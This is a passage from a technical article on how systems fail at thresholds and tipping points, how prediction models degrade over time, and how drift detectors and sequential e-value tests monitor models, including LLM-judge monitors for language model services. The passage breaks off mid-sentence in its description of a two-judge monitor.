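Many systems turn a score into a decision by comparing it with a fixed limit. Suppose a bank's fraud model scores 2,000 payments a day and sends every payment above 0.50 to human reviewers. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 0.05, the share sent to review is

1 − Φ((0.50 − m) / 0.05),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At first the mean is 0.40, so the cut-off lies two standard deviations above it and 2.3% of payments cross. If the mean drifts upwards at a steady pace, each further step carries more payments over the limit, until the mean itself reaches 0.50 and half of them cross.

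The change is more abrupt when cases resemble each other. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the share above the limit is 2.3% when the mean is 0.48, 50% when it is 0.50 and 98% when it is 0.52. Payments to a single shop might behave like this, and the bank would go from passing nearly all of them to holding nearly all of them. If the shop accounted for 2% of payments, the overall share held would rise by less than two percentage points.

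Held payments then need someone to look at them. In the simplest model of a queue, jobs arrive at random, the time each one takes varies randomly, and a single server handles them one at a time. Utilization u is the rate of arrivals divided by the rate at which the server can work. The average number of jobs waiting or in progress is

u / (1 − u).

This is 1 at 50% utilization, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. At 100% or more, the queue grows without limit. The table treats the bank's review team as one server that can handle 120 payments a day, and it uses the wider spread of scores.

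| Mean score | Payments sent to review per day | Utilization | Average number in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 46 | 38% | 0.6 |
| 0.41 | 72 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 0.42 | 110 | 91% | 10.5 |
| 0.43 | 162 | 135% | grows by about 42 a day |

The score drifts by the same amount in every row, and the fraud model may still rank payments as well as ever, but the review process breaks down. Input and score monitors are little help, because the population stability index for the shift from 0.40 to 0.42 is at most 0.16, below the customary limit of 0.2. The next step in the drift overwhelms the reviewers.

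### Feedback and critical transitions

In the cases so far, reversing the drift also reverses the damage, apart from any backlog. With feedback, reversing the drift may not be enough. Suppose that when reviews become slow, customers resend their payments and add 30% to the reviewers' work. At 110 original payments a day, the team now receives 143, more than the 120 it can review, so the backlog grows, reviews stay slow and customers keep resending. To recover, the bank has to bring original payments below about 92 a day. Between 92 and 120, the queue can either stay short or keep growing, and one busy day may be enough to turn a short queue into a growing one.

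Ecologists and climate scientists call this kind of shift a *critical transition*. In *Anticipating Critical Transitions*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) describe its basic ingredient as a positive feedback that drives the system towards a different state once it passes a critical point. They also explain that a closely connected network can look robust until it collapses, because neighbours quickly repair local damage and each recovery makes the system look stronger. Caribbean coral reefs recovered from repeated storms before a sea urchin disease triggered their large-scale collapse in the 1980s.

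The standard mathematical model of a tipping point is

dx/dt = r − x²,

where x is the state of the system and r is a condition that slowly gets worse. While r is positive, x settles at √r. After a small disturbance it returns at the rate 2√r, which falls to zero as r does. Once r is negative there is no resting point left, and x runs away. If random disturbances keep the same strength, the variance of x is proportional to 1/√r. When r falls from 1 to 0.01, recovery therefore becomes ten times slower and the variance ten times larger.

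Researchers have proposed both changes as warning signs under the name *critical slowing down*. Slow recovery also produces a third sign, rising autocorrelation, which means that each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. The bank's queue also recovers more slowly as utilization rises. A disturbance fades within a small fraction of a working day at 38% utilization but takes about four days at 91%.

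In the best-known field test, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, theory gives more reason to expect these signs in shallow lakes than in any other ecosystem.

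### How reliable the warning signs are

Even so, early warning signals have performed poorly in lakes. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied plant and animal plankton in nine lakes with long monitoring records. Only four of the 18 series showed a shift that met their criteria for a critical transition. Most signals were no better than chance at predicting whether a transition would occur, even though the researchers had chosen the data processing that gave each method its best results. One machine-learning detector correctly classified 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a transition but only 20% of those that were not.

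Boettiger and Hastings (2012) had already measured this trade-off in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*. For each of three datasets, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, then simulated 500 records from each model. The table gives the results for rising variance.

| Dataset | Approaching transitions detected, at a 5% false alarm rate | False alarm rate, when 90% are detected |
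|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 5.4% | 93% |

In two of the three cases, the sign was practically useless, even though the test favoured it by simulating only transitions of the type that the theory assumes. Comparing the two models' fit to the data worked better, detecting 61%, 34% and 100% of approaching transitions at the same 5% false alarm rate.

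Case histories make early warning signs look more reliable than they are, because researchers tend to examine records of systems they already know collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) selected simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance and found that these could also show them, so a fair test must include systems that did not collapse as well.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared temperature records from five bee colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation with records from five that survived. They measured how well warning signs such as variance and autocorrelation separated the two groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. A simple fall in average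 temperature scored best, at 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise figures, but the paper's simulations gave similar results. Even in a model colony that was nearing a critical point, a year of data produced no lasting significant signal, and the signs took about 1,600 days to emerge.

Some abrupt changes give no such sign even in theory. Scheffer and colleagues give large external shocks as an example, and add that a system can also slow down for unrelated reasons, such as a drop in temperature. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews cases of both kinds. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes transitions before which variance and autocorrelation fall instead of rising. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021), a laboratory study of heat-driven sound oscillations, faster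 changes left less time between warning and transition. Runs with constant settings did not produce false warnings, so the signs can work under controlled conditions with dense measurements.

These warning signs therefore have a narrow use in AI systems. Majority votes, chains of steps and fixed cut-offs can break down without any feedback, so there is no general reason to expect slower recovery beforehand. A software update that changes behaviour in one step involves no gradual approach to breakdown that could be detected. The signs are more plausible for queues, retries and models that learn from data shaped by their own decisions. Even there, the bee study suggests watching the plain average first.

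### How prediction models age

The best-known study of sudden decline in prediction models is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). In it, Vela, Sharp and colleagues applied four standard methods to each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. The methods were a linear regression, two techniques based on decision trees, and a small neural network. The team chose data without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at the start.

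They then ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they trained a model on a year of data up to a random date and tested it after a random delay. They measured the relative error

E = MSE(t₀ + Δt) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ the training date and Δt the model's age. A value of 1 means no change. Of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, 91% degraded with age.

Some models got worse suddenly. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its error shot up, while a linear regression on the same data remained accurate. In other combinations of model and dataset, the median error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad cases widened, so a monitor that tracked only the median would have missed much of the change. When one weather model's training period was shortened from a year to three months, its errors followed a stronger seasonal cycle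 with higher peaks.

Vela and colleagues left the causes to later work. One possible cause is that methods based on decision trees cannot predict values beyond the range they saw in training, so a steady trend may do no harm until it leaves that range. This would not explain the neural network's failure, though.

NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023), a blog post by a company that sells monitoring software, turned the study's 91% figure into a headline about models in general, which the study does not support. Fifteen of the datasets came from US airports and eleven from large companies' shares, so these two fields made up 104 of the 128 combinations, and different airports or shares are likely to have bad periods at the same time. The study gives no threshold for how large or lasting an increase in error had to be to count as degradation. It also tested no language models.

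A more recent medical study, *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, also reports variability alongside the average. Researchers trained small language models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022 in 90-day windows. With ordinary training, the smallest model's F1 score, which combines missed fractures and false detections, averaged 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows. A modified training method raised the average to 0.750 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.084. Some of the remaining variation is bound to be due to chance, but a single five-year average would have hidden all of it.

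### Zillow's exit from home buying

The model that the American property company Zillow used to forecast home prices is a popular example of failure in the real world. The company's Zillow Offers service bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them, so it had to forecast each home's future price. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

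The accounts published that day show a sudden deterioration. The homes business lost $118 million before tax in the first half of 2021 and $422 million in the third quarter. About $304 million of the third-quarter loss was a write-down on homes that the company had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. Without the write-down, the quarter's loss would still have been about $118 million, the same as in the previous six months.

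Forecasting was only one explanation for the closure. Two weeks earlier, Zillow had stopped signing new purchases and blamed a renovation backlog and limited operational capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). In its quarterly announcement, the company also attributed lower than expected revenue to limited renovation and resale capacity. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold 3,032. In the queue model, arrivals were more than three times departures, and the stock of unsold homes grew by over 6,600. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gave less weight to the labour shortage that the company first cited, writing that Zillow had misread the pandemic housing market and overpaid.

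These explanations overlap, because the longer a home waits for builders and buyers, the further ahead the company must forecast its price. If price surprises in different months are independent, the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the waiting time, so going from three months to six increases it by 41%. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reported that the company had found prices too hard to predict about six months ahead and that the business needed too much capital. Strategy also mattered. Barton argued that expanding the service would make earnings too volatile, and a company with fewer homes on its books could have survived the same percentage error.

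It is much harder to say whether the pricing model drifted. Concept drift would explain the overpaying, but so would bidding high on purpose to gain volume, or owners accepting mainly the offers that were too generous. Distinguishing these explanations would require the forecast errors by month of purchase and the gap between each forecast and the offer made, and the announcement contains neither. Zillow is therefore weak evidence of a model silently degrading, though it is good evidence that forecast errors become dangerous when a company buys faster than it can sell.

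### When only the alarm is sudden

Zillow's loss looked sudden partly because of how it was reported. The company bought the homes from July through September, but investors learned of the write-down on a single day in November. Monitors can make a steady decline look like a sudden collapse in the same way.

Suppose a system's accuracy starts at 90% and falls by 0.4 points every month, and the operator scores 1,000 cases from each month using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The test has a 22% chance of raising an alarm on the second month's cases, 52% on the fourth's and 79% on the sixth's. The chance of at least one alarm so far passes 50% with the third month's cases. If labels take three months to arrive, the operator can't score those cases until month six, when accuracy is already down to 87.6%. If the first alarm comes then, a dashboard that shows only green or red will make the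 steady decline look like a sudden breakdown.

An operator can find out which kind of threshold is at work by replotting the scores by the date of each case instead of the date its label arrived. If the scores decline in a straight line, the monitor made the change look sudden, and more labels or faster ones would have given an earlier alarm. If the outcome stayed flat and then dropped, measuring it better would have given little extra warning. The operator then needs to watch whatever was using up the margin, such as the error rate of each redundant model, the reliability of single steps, the distance between typical scores and the cut-off, or the utilization of the people who handle exceptions.

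## Experiments that inject drift into one part of the data

Averaging dilutes faults in small slices of the data, so a monitor of overall accuracy should miss them. On a live system, nobody knows for certain when the data drifted, so nobody can count the drifts that a monitor missed. Researchers therefore create the drift themselves. They take a dataset whose patterns are stable, train a model on one part and feed it the rest in batches to simulate data arriving over time. From a chosen batch onwards, they corrupt one slice, for instance by reversing its correct answers. They also run clean streams so that they can count a detector's false alarms as well as the drifts it missed.

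The usual alternative is to retrain the model after every alarm and rank detectors by its resulting accuracy. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that a gain in accuracy does not show that the detector found any drift. Up to a point, detectors that raise more alarms do better, apparently because the model is retrained on newer data.

### What the standard detectors compute

DDM, the Drift Detection Method, tracks a model's error rate from the start of the stream. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed it in 2004. After case i, the error rate so far is pᵢ and its standard error is sᵢ. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares a drift when

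pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

The system then trains a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning.

Because the error rate covers the whole history, a small change can have too little effect on it to be detected. Suppose a model has been 90% accurate for 10,000 cases, so that p_min is 10%, s_min is 0.3% and the drift line is at 10.9%. If accuracy falls to 50% for all traffic, pᵢ + sᵢ crosses the line after about 150 more cases. If it falls to 50% for only 2% of traffic, the overall error rate rises to 10.8%, and pᵢ + sᵢ never gets above about 10.83%. DDM would then signal drift only by chance, however long the fault lasted. A longer healthy history lowers the line. After 40,000 healthy cases, DDM would detect the same fault, but only after about 29,000 more cases.

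Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed ADWIN (adaptive windowing) in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* so that users would not have to guess the right window length. ADWIN keeps recent results in a window and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the average error differs too much between the parts, ADWIN reports a drift and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change.

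ADWIN's limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray by chance. In the simplest case, a single cut into two halves of n cases each, an unchanged system will show a difference of ε or more with a probability of at most

2 · exp(−nε²).

Keeping this below 0.1% requires about 48 cases in each half for a difference of 40 points, and about 119,000 for a difference of 0.8 points. ADWIN's own limit has to be stricter because ADWIN tries many cuts.

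Variations on these ideas include EDDM, which measures the distance between successive errors, and CUSUM and Page-Hinkley, which add up small deviations until the sum passes a limit. In their standard form, all of these detectors monitor the stream as a whole. Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, list ten earlier comparisons of such detectors, all of which classified drifts by speed. They found that the field had largely neglected how much of the data changed. To fill this gap, they built 2,760 test streams, sorted by whether a drift affects one class of outcome or several, and whether it affects all of a class or only part of it.

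### How small a slice the detectors can find

The loan benchmark by Giobergia and colleagues varies the size of the slice in which the rule for correct decisions changes. Each invented applicant has nine attributes, such as salary, age and house value, and the researchers used random combinations of these to define the slices. One 5% slice, for example, consisted of people aged 29 to 78 in a single postcode area with one of the three lowest education levels. At batch t, the chance that an applicant in the slice falls under the new rule is

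1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − 100)/100)),

which rises from 2% at the start to 50% at batch 100 and 98% at batch 200.

The experiment covered slice sizes from 1% to 100% of applicants, with 100 runs for each size, half of them without drift. Each run used a small decision tree trained on 10,000 applicants and then applied to 200 batches of 1,000. The experiment tested DDM, EDDM and two detectors based on Hoeffding's inequality. All four were nearly perfect once the slice made up about 10% of the data, but none was satisfactory for much smaller slices. The errors on small slices were missed drift, since false alarms were about as rare as on large slices. As slices grew, DDM's miss rate fell first and EDDM's last.

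The researchers had searched for each detector's best settings on this same benchmark, so poor configuration does not explain the misses. A shortage of data does not explain them either, because a 1% slice contributes about 2,000 of the 200,000 applicants in a run, far more than needed to test that slice alone.

Some of the missed cases must have been detectable even from overall accuracy. If an analyst had compared the first 50 batches with the last 50, the difference would have had a standard error of at most 0.32 points, so a one-point decline would usually have stood out. A detector that checks continually needs strict limits to avoid false alarms, which makes it worse at finding slow declines than a single comparison over a long period. The 10% boundary is therefore specific to this benchmark and would change with the length of the stream, the speed of the drift, and how often the old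 and new rules agree.

### DriftInspector: testing every slice

The obvious response is to test the slices separately. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) presents DriftInspector, a tool that does this for every combination of recorded attributes that covers at least a minimum share of the data, for example 1%. It finds these combinations during training with a standard data-mining algorithm. The slices overlap, so a young woman employed in the private sector belongs to the slice of women, the slice of young women and many others.

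After deployment, DriftInspector compares a current window with a reference window. If the model gets α cases right and β wrong in a slice, the tool estimates the slice's accuracy and the variance of that estimate from a Beta distribution:

μ = (α + 1) / (α + β + 2)

ν = μ(1 − μ) / (α + β + 3).

This amounts to adding one right and one wrong answer to the count, which keeps tiny slices from producing extreme estimates. The tool then computes the statistic of Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages,

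t = |μ_R − μ_C| / √(ν_R + ν_C),

where R marks the reference window and C the current one. It raises an alarm if t exceeds 5 in any slice. The whole population counts as a slice too, so the tool also looks for global drift. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, an improvement can set off the alarm as well.

In one of the experiments, each window held about 4,070 people, so a 2% slice held about 81. If the model got 73 of the 81 right in the reference window and 41 in the current one, t would be 6.0, above the limit of 5, and the alarm would go off. A similar fall in a 1% slice, from 37 right to 20 out of 41, would give a t of 4.4, too low to trigger the alarm. The limit of 5 suits the number of tests. With 192,099 slices, a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would require about 5.15 if t followed a normal distribution.

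The 192,099 slices come from Adult, a set of census records on 48,842 people that a model uses to predict income bracket. Gama and colleagues had used Adult as an example of stable data, and DDM never raised an alarm on it. The second dataset, CelebA, has 205,599 photographs of celebrities and yielded 26,597 slices. The model here predicts whether annotators labelled a person attractive, a target the researchers chose because it is subjective and might drift. They do not recommend building such a model for any other purpose.

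They divided each stream into 30 batches. They left the first ten clean, corrupted the next ten increasingly, and held the corruption constant in the last ten. On Adult, they reversed correct answers in a random slice, which is concept drift. On CelebA, they blurred the photographs, which changes only the inputs. The table gives the average results over all slice sizes for DriftInspector and four of the seven detectors they compared it with. One of the four, KSWIN, compares the distribution of recent results with that of older ones.

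| Detector | Adult: drifts missed | Adult: false alarms | CelebA: drifts missed | CelebA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DDM | 25.3% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| Page-Hinkley | 26.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% |
| KSWIN | 39.4% | 41.5% | 1.7% | 86.1% |
| ADWIN | 45.4% | 0.0% | 24.3% | 0.0% |

On CelebA, Page-Hinkley and KSWIN missed slightly fewer drifts than DriftInspector, but only because they raised alarms so readily. KSWIN signaled drift on 98% of the corrupted streams and 86% of the clean ones, so its alarms were almost useless for telling the two apart. ADWIN raised no false alarms but missed many drifts. On Adult, the methods were nearly perfect for slices of 10% or more, so DriftInspector's advantage there comes from smaller slices.

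All seven competing methods monitored only the overall stream. Running DDM or ADWIN separately on every slice would be a fairer comparison, but the researchers measured only the speed of this approach, which took at least 100 times as long as DriftInspector. Their results therefore support slicing in general more than DriftInspector's particular test. The limit of 5 was also close to the best value for small slices on Adult, which makes the Adult figures look better than they should, although the same limit worked well on CelebA.

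DriftInspector also ranks the slices by t, which helps an engineer find the fault. In one run, the researchers blurred photographs of young people with wavy hair, big lips and lipstick, who made up 7.5% of the test set. Accuracy in that slice fell by 62 points. The slice ranked 17th, and many of the slices above it were narrower versions of the same group.

When drift affected the whole stream, the tool usually roughly matched or beat the other detectors. Its one clear failure was on simulated readings from a faulty digital display, where it missed 56% of drifts and raised false alarms on 45% of clean streams. None of the other detectors did much better than chance there either.

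A less exhaustive approach is to group similar cases into clusters and run one detector in each. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, did this with ADWIN on five datasets and retrained the model only where a cluster's detector found drift. This reduced retraining effort by up to 75% compared with methods that adapt continually, while accuracy stayed competitive, though regular retraining on a sliding window often gave the best predictions. Clustering does not require listing attribute combinations, but an engineer may find it harder to tell what the cases in a failing cluster have in common.

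### SHIFT: where accuracy fell, and why

An operator who knows which slice got worse still has to find out what to repair. SHIFT, a method from Singh and colleagues, first tests where performance fell and then which variables could explain it. It compares two datasets, such as two hospitals or two periods, and does not monitor a continuous stream. The user sets two limits beforehand, ε for the smallest share of the population a slice can have and τ for the largest acceptable decline.

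The "where" stage has one test for changes in the mix of inputs and another for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For the latter, let Z₀(x) be the model's expected error on a person with features x under the old relation, and Z₁(x) the same under the new one. The hypothesis that all is well states that

E₁[Z₁(X) − Z₀(X) | X in A] ≤ τ

for every slice A with at least the minimum share, where E₁ is the average over the new population. SHIFT estimates Z₀ and Z₁, gathers the people for whom the estimated increase exceeds τ, and tests that group on separate data.

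If this test finds a problem, the "how" stage examines one variable, or a small set of variables, at a time. It constructs a hypothetical change involving only those variables and tests whether that change accounts for the decline, to within τ, in every slice. A variable stays on the list of possible causes unless the data rule it out. With little data, the list can therefore include many variables that played no part in the decline, and someone who knows the system has to check it.

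In one hard simulation, SHIFT detected a small subgroup's decline 56% of the time. The subgroup made up 7.8% of the population, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. The simulation used 2,000 cases from each setting, rather than the 8,000 used in the other simulations, because the competing methods were slow. It was repeated only a few times, so the 56% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. In a companion simulation where only the mix of inputs changed, SHIFT detected the problem 94% of the time, compared with 46% and 0% for the two competing methods.

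Another simulation tested the explanations by changing the influence of two variables on the outcome, one of them a lot and the other too little to matter. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.9%. SHIFT correctly flagged only the variable with the large change. A conventional regression flagged both because it tests for any change, however small.

For a test on real data, the researchers trained a model on census records from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance. They then applied it to Louisiana, where the share with public insurance was 40.4%, compared with 19.9% in Nebraska. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a slice containing half of the Louisiana sample. Using SHIFT, they found that demographic variables could explain the decline. They then compared retraining the model for everyone with using the demographic variables to change predictions only for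 the affected slice.

The results are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen insured person above a randomly chosen uninsured one, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Everyone | Slice hurt by the move to Louisiana | Slice hurt by general retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% (67.0–71.4) | 59.0% (55.3–62.3) | not reported |
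| Retrained for everyone | 73.0% (71.0–75.0) | 67.3% (64.0–70.4) | 41.8% (24.6–59.2) |
| Changed only in the affected slice | 74.8% (72.8–76.8) | 67.7% (64.4–70.4) | 66.4% (46.8–83.6) |

Both repairs helped the affected slice about equally. General retraining seems to have damaged a different slice, a local fault that a rise in the overall score would hide. The evidence is weak, though, because the intervals in the last column are wide and overlap.

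In the hospital readmission study, SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both kinds of change. Singh and colleagues treat a variable flagged for both as a hint that its definition has changed, and this hint led them to find that the visits had been counted inconsistently. They recommend choosing ε so that the smallest slice has at least 100 cases.

### Gradual and abrupt drift

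The injected drifts in these slice experiments built up gradually, which makes them harder to detect even when they affect all the data. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten detectors on 16 datasets, some from real insect sensors and others artificial. The researchers set a longest permitted delay after each drift. The first alarm within that time counts as a detection, later ones within it count as harmless repeats, and any alarm outside it is false. The overall score is

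M₁ = (share of drifts detected) · (1 − share of alarms that are false) · (1 − average delay / longest permitted delay),

where the share of false alarms leaves out the repeats. A detector that finds 80% of drifts, with a quarter of its alarms false and half the permitted delay used up on average, would score 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Gradual drifts were mostly harder to detect than abrupt ones, and no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. ADWIN's false alarms don't necessarily contradict its perfect record in the DriftInspector experiments, because one study measured the share of clean streams with an alarm and the other measured the share of alarms that were false. The settings also differed. Iovine and colleagues left every detector at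 its defaults, which probably put some at a disadvantage.

The scoring may also exaggerate how hard gradual drift is to detect. If a drift is still building up when the time allowed for detection runs out, a detector that goes off later gets both a miss and a false alarm for the same event.

Detector rankings also depend on which model's errors the detectors monitor. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, DDM raised a false alarm about once in 238,000 cases when it monitored a simple probabilistic model, but about once in 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. It missed 70% of the drifts with the probabilistic model and 40% with the decision tree.

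A model that keeps learning after deployment can adapt so quickly that it corrects its errors before a detector has registered enough of them to raise an alarm. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) reports that an adaptive random forest with default settings can hide even strong drifts from detectors that accumulate errors. The paper also reports the opposite problem of too many alarms, with 86 on one stream that had a single gradual drift. Switching off the model's own adaptation makes the errors visible again, but it lowered accuracy after a complete change by up to 24 points.

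### What injected drift leaves out

Injected drift is usually simpler than real drift. In the DriftInspector experiments, the researchers appear to have chosen the corrupted slice from the list the tool was monitoring, so the tool never had to find a group that its attributes could not describe. They also kept the corruption in place once it had built up. None of these slice experiments included a fault that comes and goes, so they provide much more evidence about localized than intermittent degradation.

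The detectors also received the correct labels promptly. This is realistic for online advertising, where clicks arrive within minutes, but not for the loan applications that the standard benchmark simulates. Researchers have started to study how to choose which cases to label when labels are scarce, for example in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025).

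Slices based on recorded attributes are least suited to text and images. Singh and colleagues tried SHIFT's "where" stage on online comments, representing each comment by 768 numbers from a language model. A classifier of toxic comments was 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mentioned women than on the others. SHIFT found evidence that accuracy was more than five points lower in a slice containing at least 5% of the comments. The researchers had to review these comments with GPT-4o's help to learn what they had in common, and found more discussion of politics, race and identity.

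An alarm may also lead operators to the wrong repair. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, shows that error-based detectors go off when only the mix of inputs has changed. Operators often respond by retraining, but Oda argues that this can waste labels and worsen calibration if the relation between inputs and answers is still the same.

The DriftInspector team also tested the tool on one drift that they had not created. They took 33,716 emails from 1999 to 2005, part of a public collection from the energy company Enron, and trained a spam filter on the earliest third. As spammers changed their methods, the filter let more spam through, and overall monitors detected this. The share of legitimate mail that the filter blocked stayed steady overall, but it rose from nearly zero to more than 80% among legitimate emails containing the words "date" or "schedule". The company had begun sending automated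 internal messages with those words, and the filter was treating them as spam. The overall detectors missed the change because it affected too few emails. Nobody knows how many other slices drifted in those years, so this example cannot provide a miss rate for DriftInspector.

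## Tests of monitors for language model services

The detectors in the previous section received the correct answer for every case. Services built on language models rarely have correct answers, because paying people to rate every reply would cost too much. Operators therefore often have an LLM judge score each reply on *rubrics* such as helpfulness and correctness. A dashboard tracks the average score, and a team investigates when it falls.

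But the judge is also a model, usually one that runs on another company's servers and can change without notice. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that a falling score can mean either a worse product or a stricter judge. A team that guesses wrong may roll back a healthy product or dismiss a real decline.

A new judge version can change which outputs are selected as well as the average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced version 3.1 of the language model Mistral-Small with version 3.2 as the judge in a pipeline that picks the best 30% of a set of proposals. The proposals stayed the same, but 59% of the selection changed, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. *PromptOps* (2026) uses *judge drift* for a different problem, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because users' requests have changed.

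### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A standard test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when run once, on a number of cases chosen beforehand. A monitor repeats the test as new cases arrive and raises an alarm at the first significant result, so each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), testing a fair coin at five points during 200 flips produced a false alarm 16.5% of the time. In a simulated school trial in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), testing 100 times raised the rate to 37.6%.

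Successive looks share most of their data, so 100 looks do not make a false alarm almost certain. But once the data have grown a hundredfold, the old cases hardly affect the result, and the test has in effect a fresh 5% chance of a false alarm. A monitor that runs for long enough is therefore practically certain to raise one. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Researchers also test repeatedly by hand. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

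A rolling window makes the problem worse because it discards old cases, so each time its contents have been completely replaced, the monitor is in effect running a new test. Li ran a rolling test at the 5% level after every observation in simulated streams of 240 observations. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

The permitted error can be divided among repeated looks at the data, as it can among many slices. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* and found that it greatly reduces power, because the correction ignores the overlap between looks.

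### Evidence as winnings

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. An operator can check it at any time without raising the false alarm rate. It can be thought of as the wealth of someone who bets that the system has become worse.

Suppose the system normally gets 10% of its answers wrong. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each case. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each case multiplies the wealth by

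1 + λ(L − 0.10),

where λ, between 0 and 10, sets the size of the bet. With λ = 4.44, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 5 and a right one by 0.556. While the error rate stays at 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 1, so the bets are fair and the bettor can expect no profit. The bettor may change λ from case to case, but only before seeing the result.

*Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often a bettor can get rich from fair bets:

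P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose each bettor stops as soon as their wealth reaches 20. Because all bets are fair, the average final wealth cannot exceed 1 under any stopping rule. If a share p of bettors reached 20, they alone would contribute at least 20p to that average, so p can be at most 1/20. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the monitor runs forever and someone checks it after every case.

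If the error rate jumps to 50%, the same bets become very profitable. Three wrong answers and three right ones bring the wealth to 5³ × 0.556³ ≈ 21.4. On average, the wealth reaches 20 after about seven cases, while the fixed test described earlier needed eight. Stopping early can save a lot of data. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, a fixed test needs 280 flips to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. A sequential test that uses the same kind of wealth needs about 139 flips on average.

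Dilution still slows detection with e-processes. If the fault affects only 2% of traffic, even the best possible bet on the overall error rate needs about 8,600 cases, nearly as many as the fixed test.

When the schedule of looks at the data is known in advance, other methods can be more powerful than tests that allow stopping at any time, as *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes. The e-processes in the coin and school simulations had false alarm rates of only about 2% to 3%, below the permitted 5%, so they were more conservative than necessary.

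A long healthy period can also delay the alarm. If the bettor keeps λ at 4.44 through 100 cases of normal operation, the wealth typically shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁶, and after a fault starts it takes about 72 cases to get back to 1. The bettor can avoid this by betting very little until evidence appears, or by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below that. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that with resetting and an alarm threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. This bound grows with m, so it does not limit false alarms over an indefinite run. A threshold of one million keeps the chance to at most 1% for the first 10,000 cases, and a jump from 10% to 50% errors would still set off the alarm after roughly 27 cases.

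### Li's monitor: two judges and a test for every topic

Li builds a monitor for language model services from such bets. A cheap judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every reply. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, costs eight times as much per call and scores only a random sample. The monitor combines them by *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the sample to correct the cheap scores:

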